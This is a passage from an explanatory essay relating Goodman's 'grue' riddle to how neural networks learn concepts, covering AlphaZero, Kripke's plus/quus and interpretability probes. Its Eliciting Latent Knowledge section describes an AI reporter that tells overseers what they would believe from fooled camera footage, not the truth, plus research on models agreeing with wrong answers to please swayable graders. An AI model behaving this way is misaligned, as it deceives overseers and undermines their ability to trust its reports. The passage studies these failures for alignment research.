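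This doesn't contradict Shani and colleagues, because Zaslavsky and colleagues judged accuracy by human colour perception rather than by distances inside a model. Another 2018 paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, suggests that the same principle could help give machines human-like colour categories.

Many languages have one ordinary word for both green and blue, such as *xanh* in Vietnamese. Linguists call such a word "grue", but it differs from Goodman's predicate because it covers one continuous range of colours, and a speaker can apply it by looking, without knowing the date or who has examined the thing.

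A calculation shows how differently the two kinds of grue perform. Suppose that half of all stones are green and half are blue, and that someone has examined half the stones of each colour before *t*.

| Words available | Bits the word carries about the stone | Bits the listener learns about its colour |
|---|---|---|
| "green" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| The linguists' "grue" for both | 0 | 0 |
| Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" | 1 | 0 |

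A listener who doesn't know whether anyone examined the stone before *t* learns nothing about its colour from Goodman's "grue" or "bleen", so the speaker's effort is wasted. This may help explain why languages have the linguists' kind of grue and not Goodman's. But the calculation assumes that listeners want to know the colour, and the effort is wasted only when people talk about both stones examined before *t* and stones that weren't. If they discuss only stones examined before *t*, "grue" and "bleen" are as efficient as "green" and "blue".

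### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A model can also have useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't use and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

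They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they calculated a direction that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it searched and rejected. They then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it chose better moves in new positions that involved the same concept. They counted a concept as novel only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than patterns from human games did.

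Four grandmasters solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves that AlphaZero would have played, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The result suggests that a concept can be unfamiliar to people without being gerrymandered. An expert could pick up what the example positions had in common and apply it to new ones. Nobody could teach Goodman's "grue" this way before *t*, because a student who saw only green emeralds would learn "green". The players could also see everything relevant on the board, whereas image classifiers use some features that people cannot perceive.

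The study provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, since the first filter removed any that the weaker network failed to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Those deeper layers may use concepts that chess players don't have, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't detect.

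## Can one tell which concept a model has learned before the cases diverge?

A model's past answers cannot show which of two concepts it has learned if the concepts agree on every past case. But a researcher can test the model on invented inputs, retrain it from a different starting point, and read or change its internal activity while it runs, none of which is possible with unexamined emeralds. These methods can rule out many rival concepts, though usually only ones that somebody has thought of.

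### Plus and quus

The puzzle about "plus" that Dorst linked to Goodman's riddle comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and it would remain even with unlimited evidence about a person. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

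x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far fits both functions. If she replies that she was following a general rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way.

The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, not how she knows that she did, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. Goodman took the meanings of "green" and "grue" for granted and asked which of the two to project. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, quotes Kripke's own version of the contrast. Kripke asks who can say that he "did not mean grue by 'green'" in the past. If he did, he should now call the sky green and not the grass.

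The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the sceptic's reply to the claim that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. The sceptic redefines quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for her to add. Kripke also rejected the claim that she meant plus because plus is simpler. Simplicity might help to choose between two hypotheses about what she meant, but the sceptic wants to know what fact the hypotheses are about.

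Complete access to a neural network doesn't remove this problem. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. We say that it adds and has run out of room, not that it correctly computes some other function, because its designers meant it to add. Nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows, so we can't appeal to its designers' intentions in the same way to decide which function it computes.

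An engineer can often ignore Kripke's question if she can predict the network's answers in every case she cares about. She needs a view on it when she has to decide whether an odd answer is a mistake, or when she labels something inside the network or attributes a goal to it.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a version of the problem for AI using an imagined SmartVault, a building full of machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might fool the camera, and the AI's internal calculations would have to reflect this for it to predict the video correctly.

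So the designers add a *reporter*, another part of the network that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these situations: a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, and a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

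| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Still there | Still there |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | The diamond | Gone | Still there |

Only situations like those in the top two rows can appear in training, because people would wrongly label situations like the one in the last row. If people make even a few mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

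The human simulator has the structure of grue, with "people can check it" in place of "examined before *t*". Unlike grue, though, it is an ordinary concept, "what a person would conclude from this video", and the designers used such conclusions as the labels. A preference for familiar or simple concepts may therefore fail to exclude it, just as it failed to exclude running to the right in CoinRun.

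### Better data, and a proof that feedback is not enough

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that checks all hundred gets it right and will still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

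They then supposed that AI assistants could teach people more physics. This might not be enough either, because training a network to predict something may take far less computation than discovering an explanation that people can follow. Finally, they imagined people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people would no longer know how to label the cases. They concluded that researchers would have to combine better data with some way of making training favour the direct translator.

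The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the AI's internal state. A human simulator could do well under this proposal, even though it otherwise ignores most of that state. It could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video, and its answers would then vary a great deal without being any more honest.

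In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this difficulty. Suppose the people or systems grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any particular agent among those that do as well as possible in training, it may produce one that simulates the graders instead of an honest one. If the graders make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training will simulate the graders.

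The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that do have a preference, for instance because they inspect the network's internal activity. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An agent that thinks in terms of grue would violate this assumption, so the theorem addresses an easier problem than Goodman's.

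Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling the model how reliable its feedback is. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned *s* points, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label in each prompt described how easily the grader could be swayed, as a percentage that rose with *s*. After training, the researchers set the label to 0 per cent, a value the model had never seen. The model then agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve.

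This is a promising result on an easy version of the problem. Whenever *s* was below 1 in training, honesty earned more reward than agreement, so the model only had to continue that pattern. In the SmartVault, however, no training case rewards the reporter for contradicting what people believe.

### Constructing cases that separate the concepts

The most direct test is to give the model an input on which the candidate concepts disagree. If a network reads the date from a timestamp, an engineer can attach a date after *t* to a picture of a green stone and check whether the network answers "green". This would expose a network that had learned to apply "green" to grue things, even before *t*. But the engineer has to suspect that the date matters, and the network may also respond to signs of the date that she forgot to change.

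Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how much difference such cases can make. He trained a language model to play a game in which it should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. He then fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect the true bit. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. With a rival they are always opposite, so

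true bit = required answer XOR rival,

where "rival" is 1 if the speaker is a rival and 0 otherwise. This is the equation that connects green with grue.

He scored the probes by how often they rank a random case with a true bit of 1 above a random case with a true bit of 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. At the network's final layer, probes fitted only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. These probes were tracking the required answer, which is the opposite of the true bit on rivals, and they scored 0.994 for it. Someone who took them for truth detectors might have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or erased the truth. Probes fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit.

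The mixed data also contained about twice as many examples, so the separating cases may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The larger limitation is that Jayabahu could label the rival cases because he knew the truth, whereas nobody can label them for the SmartVault.

### Models that disagree with each other

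A researcher who can't think of the rival concept may still discover that there is one. She can train several models on the same data and look for new inputs, which don't need labels, on which the models disagree. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both perfect on held-out allies, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The disagreement shows that the ally cases did not settle how to classify the rival cases, but it doesn't show which probe tracks the truth.

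The method assumes that different training runs will learn different concepts. Suppose training leads to the same shortcut in 95 per cent of runs and to the human concept in the rest. Ten independent runs will then all learn the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the researcher will see no disagreement. She can improve her chances by training the models to disagree with one another on unlabelled inputs. But countless rules always fit the data and disagree elsewhere, so she then needs a way to ignore the pointless ones.

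In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an AI that gets its reward from pictures of people. The smiling people have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". Later the AI learns to change the writing, so the text no longer matches the expression. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, and extending a concept or goal across such a break *concept extrapolation*. He proposes that the AI should detect the break and generate several candidates for what the reward was about, here the smile and the word, instead of continuing with one of them.

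He uses unlabelled data to decide which candidates are worth considering. Suppose that each training image shows either two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, one above the other. People see two possible rules, going by the top digit or going by the bottom one. A computer could equally go by the upper left curve of either digit, or by hundreds of other details. If many later images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, other distinctions matter.

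This is a sensible way to narrow the choice, because it concentrates on the differences that actually occur. It can't help before they occur, and no picture taken before *t* shows a difference between green and grue. Armstrong also accepts that a concept may have more than one reasonable successor. For example, the everyday notion of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. In such cases, past use doesn't determine what the concept should cover, so people have to decide. He thinks that how often extrapolation will work for human values is largely an experimental question.

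### Reading what the network stores

Probes can also be useful when nobody can label the difficult cases, if they carry over from the easy ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, the answer to an addition problem in Bob's cases was the correct sum with its first digit increased by one. The researchers fitted probes only on Alice's cases and then applied them to Bob's.

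The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When fitted only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent. A separate detector learned what the network's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual activity. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, on the same scale as Jayabahu's.

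A probe fitted on Alice's cases could track either the truth or what the model is about to answer. Mallen and colleagues faced this ambiguity before Jayabahu studied it. Their probes mostly tracked the truth, while several of his tracked the required answer. The layer seems to explain much of the difference. Mallen and colleagues found that probes from the middle layers carried over best. In Jayabahu's experiments, probes fitted only on allies ranked the rival cases perfectly at some earlier layers but went wrong at later ones, nearer the output.

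This gives researchers a practical rule, but the evidence for it comes from models trained to make simple errors on questions with known answers. Applying the rule to a model whose errors nobody can check means projecting it to rather different cases.

### A map from any network to any algorithm

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers test what the network uses by changing its internal activity and watching the output. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the network records whether the name before "gave" is the first or second name mentioned, then outputs the other. To test this, researchers run the network on a sentence where the first name comes before "gave", copy the part of its activity that supposedly records this position, and put it into the original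 run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should switch to "Kristi".

The record may be spread over many units, so researchers first use a *map* to convert the activity into new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and convert everything back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that for any given output each layer has some activity that produces it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

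The proof works because each layer still contains the whole input in some form. From that, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do, and then produce the activity that makes the network give that answer. The map therefore performs the computation that is attributed to the network in the explanation.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. On sentences like the one about the mango, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a different task, comparing pairs of inputs, the match with an untrained network was above 80 per cent.

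A small case shows how the riddle comes back. Network 2, which stores grue (*g*) and whether a stone went unexamined before *t* (*s*), names every colour correctly. The map

*h* = *g* + *s* − 2*gs*

recovers green (*h*) from what it stores. An experimenter can use the map to switch *h* while leaving *s* alone, and the network's answer will change just as it should if the network stored green. She can also switch *g* directly and confirm that it stores grue. With both maps allowed, her interventions support both explanations.

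### Must the map be simple?

The natural reply is to rule out such maps and allow only simple ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects Sutter and colleagues' theorem with an older philosophical worry that almost any physical system implements any computation if we may interpret its states freely. It describes the maps the theorem needs as "rather gerrymandered" and very complex.

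In practice, "simple" usually means *linear*, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This excludes the map from *g* and *s* to *h*, because it multiplies *g* by *s*. Linear maps also gave more believable results in the mango task. Their match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and otherwise roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but said they could not turn the intuition into a formal argument.

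The case for simplicity is stronger here than it was with emeralds, because an interpreter doesn't choose a network's units the way a grue speaker can choose her basic words. The next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of those units, so it can easily use any information that a linear map can find. This makes linearity a reasonable first assumption about how networks store concepts. But Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks stored information in ways that no linear map captures, and a researcher who insists on linear maps will miss that information.

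According to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear maps can also produce false positives by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another safeguard is to test a map on cases not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match was poor. Such a test is a good way to catch a map that has only memorised its examples.

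Neither safeguard would help the engineer who labelled the grue unit in Network 2 "green". Her reading is linear and will pass on every new stone before *t*, while the correct map is more complicated and does no better on those stones. She could discover the error only by changing *s* artificially, which she would do only if she already suspected that *s* mattered.
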